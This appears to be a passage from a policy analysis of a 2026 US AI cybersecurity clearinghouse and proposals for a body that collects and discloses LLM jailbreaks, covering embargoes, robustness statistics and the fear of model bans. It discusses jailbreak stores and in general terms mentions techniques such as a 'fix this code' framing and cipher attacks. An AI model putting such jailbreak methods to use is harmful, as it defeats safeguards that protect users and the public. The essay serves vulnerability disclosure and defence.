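President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with help from other agencies and companies that volunteer. Under Section 2(d), the clearinghouse will coordinate the use of AI to scan for "software vulnerabilities", validate them, and organise the distribution of patches. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks, though during the Fable 5 dispute Axios expected the clearinghouse to sort jailbreak reports.

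The order deals with AI models separately, in Section 3, which sets up a classified test of their cyber abilities and a voluntary way for developers to give the government early access. That section doesn't provide for reports of flaws either. Because the order doesn't define "software" or "vulnerability", someone could argue that a chatbot is software and a jailbreak is a vulnerability in it, but the separate section on AI models weakens that argument.

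The clearinghouse opened as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. The White House described its purpose as securing the nation's "software and networks" in an announcement reproduced by EIN Presswire (*White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*). A senior official told reporters that the aim was to stop people duplicating work when scanning for and fixing vulnerabilities (Gold 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The White House would not name the companies taking part.

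SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. The administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that in August experts called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

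Anthropic's commitments to the government also treat the two kinds of flaw separately. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It also promised to join the Section 2(d) clearinghouse. So one developer now reports jailbreaks to the government, but it didn't name the office that receives the reports, and outside finders can't use the same route.

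No government appears to have started the process that CNAS described. The closest existing system is CERT/CC's intake, which now receives reports from FLARE-AI. CERT/CC already notifies several companies at once and publishes dated notices, so it does perhaps half of what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. It doesn't pay finders or report how long each model took to fix.

### A store of working jailbreaks

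A clearinghouse that collects unfixed jailbreaks for every major model would be an obvious target for criminals and foreign spies. Breaking into it would expose more than breaking into one developer's inbox might, because it would hold the jailbreaks for all the models, already graded by severity.

Similar stores already exist, however. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share collections of jailbreaks, and Mozilla's 0DIN keeps the ones it buys. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 came out, 0DIN tried jailbreaks from its collection and 11 worked on the first day. In the same kind of test, 130 had worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8.

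0DIN sells security products, and the shutdown interrupted its testing of Fable 5, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum. Still, the fall from 91 to 11 suggests that much of a stolen collection would be useless against the newest models, though people could use it on older ones.

Hall's result is also the best argument for keeping old jailbreaks, because a body that deleted each one after its fix could not have checked whether Fable 5 was still vulnerable to them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's shared training data for classifiers would require a permanent store too. As a compromise, the intake system could hold a new jailbreak only until every affected developer had confirmed receipt, and then move it to an offline archive for testing new models. That wouldn't remove the risk, but a thief who got into the intake system would find a few weeks of reports instead of several years' worth.

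### When to publish, and how much

Developers can rarely declare a jailbreak fixed, so under either plan an embargo that ends with the fix could go on indefinitely.

The delays are already long. On 6 April, 0DIN (2026) published an entry on a jailbreak that it rated as low severity and that affected 18 models from seven companies. The entry gives 15 July 2025 as the date of disclosure, presumably to those companies, so about nine months passed before publication, nearly six times the 45 days that CERT/CC normally allows. By April, several of the models had successors, which may be why the entry was published then.

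Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose ending the embargo after a limited period whether or not a fix exists. They don't specify a length, though they describe the older practice in software as "a few months". They also warn about what happens when companies push finders too far, citing a researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities. A fixed period is reasonable as long as publication leaves out the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree with MLCommons on leaving it out, and CERT/CC followed a similar rule in 2025 when it summarised two jailbreaks without printing them.

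A general description of a jailbreak can still help an attacker, though how much it helps varies, as Fable 5 shows. Describing the Amazon jailbreak practically gave away the prompt, because asking a model to "fix this code" takes no skill. But a reader who learns only that an attack used a cipher still has to find one that works. The body would therefore have to decide case by case how much to describe. For any jailbreak, it could publish with little risk the facts that were missing from the Fable 5 dispute: the date of the report, the companies it notified, the severity grade, and whether each company replied.

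The statistics need more care than the plan gives them. Suppose one company blocks the exact wording of a jailbreak in two days but reworded versions still work, while another takes 30 days and blocks nearly all the variants. A table of times to fix would make the first company look 15 times faster. CNAS's idea of testing variants would solve this if the body counted a jailbreak as fixed only when a standard set of rewordings also failed. The body would also have to record which version of the model passed, because Hall's 11 jailbreaks show that old techniques can work on a new release.

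Raw counts of jailbreaks are similarly misleading because they depend on how many people were looking. A company with a generous bounty and 400 testers will receive more reports than a competitor with 40 testers and an equally vulnerable model. FAR.AI avoided this problem in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by testing four leading models under the same conditions and ranking them by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably.

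FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but a few days later Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that somebody had found one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Both statements can be true, because FAR.AI had tried combinations of simple public techniques and a more inventive attacker may do better. A reader who saw only FAR.AI's result would have been misled.

In work for MLCommons, Maple and colleagues gave each model 264 harmful requests, first as plain questions and then rewritten as jailbreaks. On average, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Comparing the two rates separates a model that is easy to jailbreak from one that gives unsafe answers even to plain questions.

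Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain questions. These three may be robust, or they may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, or failed to understand the rewritten question. The language models that graded the answers also tended to mark safe ones as unsafe. A clearinghouse that published a figure for each model every quarter would have to explain complications like these to journalists and customers, who will mostly want a ranking.

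### Rivals, foreign companies and open models

The clearinghouse would depend less on goodwill between competitors than the Frontier Model Forum does. Under the Forum's agreement, a company has to choose to tell its rivals about its own weaknesses. With a clearinghouse, the person who finds a jailbreak would report it and the clearinghouse would tell everyone, so a reluctant company couldn't keep it from its competitors.

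Developers would still have to join, pay, and accept outside grades, and no company wants to be the only one with published failure rates. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that each developer promise to join a shared severity framework if its competitors do the same. The same kind of promise could cover the clearinghouse. Such a promise is easy to make, but it lets every company wait for the others.

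CNAS's plan covers foreign developers less well than Barton-Cooper and Gleave's does. A Chinese company is unlikely to report its flaws to the NSA or trust a report from it, and would be more likely to cooperate with an independent body. DeepSeek answered CERT/CC in 2025, while the American companies in the same notice published no reply, and 0DIN's 18-model entry includes models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. Neither example shows that the foreign companies fixed anything.

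Companies that refuse to take part can still appear in the statistics, at least if their models are open-weight, because anyone can download and test those without permission. MLCommons tested eight such models. The three smaller ones, all with 31 billion parameters or fewer, did much worse than the rest, with an average gap of about 21 points. Maple and colleagues call this preliminary because the sample is small. If it holds up, the models that people can most easily run at home are also among the easiest to jailbreak, and a clearinghouse could do little about copies already in circulation.

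### The fear of a ban

After June, developers have good reason to worry about any plan to report unfixed jailbreaks to the government. CNAS lists cutting off public access among the possible responses to a severe jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would notify government agencies at the same time as the developers, so officials would know of the flaw before anyone had begun to fix it.

Section 3 of the executive order says that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models, but ten days after the order was issued, the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline using export controls, a separate power. The order also says that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, which is standard wording in executive orders. When Gold Eagle opened, the main federal legal protections for companies that share security information were authorised only until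 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

CNAS replies that events in June went badly because there was no process. The government couldn't tell how severe the jailbreak was, so it used the strongest measure it had. With a standing process, officials would still make the decision, but they would first have a reliable assessment and milder options, such as a patch or identity checks. This argument is persuasive about the technical dispute, but less so about the distrust between Anthropic and the administration.

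Another reply is that officials will hear about serious jailbreaks anyway. Amazon's chief executive told them about this one by phone, without a severity grade or a comparison with other models. A clearinghouse report would include both. The government could reassure developers by publishing in advance how it will respond to each grade, with nothing stronger than a patch for the lowest. Anthropic has similarly promised to start deploying temporary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

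Finders also have reason to worry, because neither the order nor CNAS's plan gives them a safe harbor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave promise clearer limits on what finders can publish, but a private body can't stop a developer from suing or a prosecutor from bringing charges. Unless developers and the government both agree to protect people who report through it, an anonymous jailbreaker who finds a serious flaw might still decide it is safer to say nothing.
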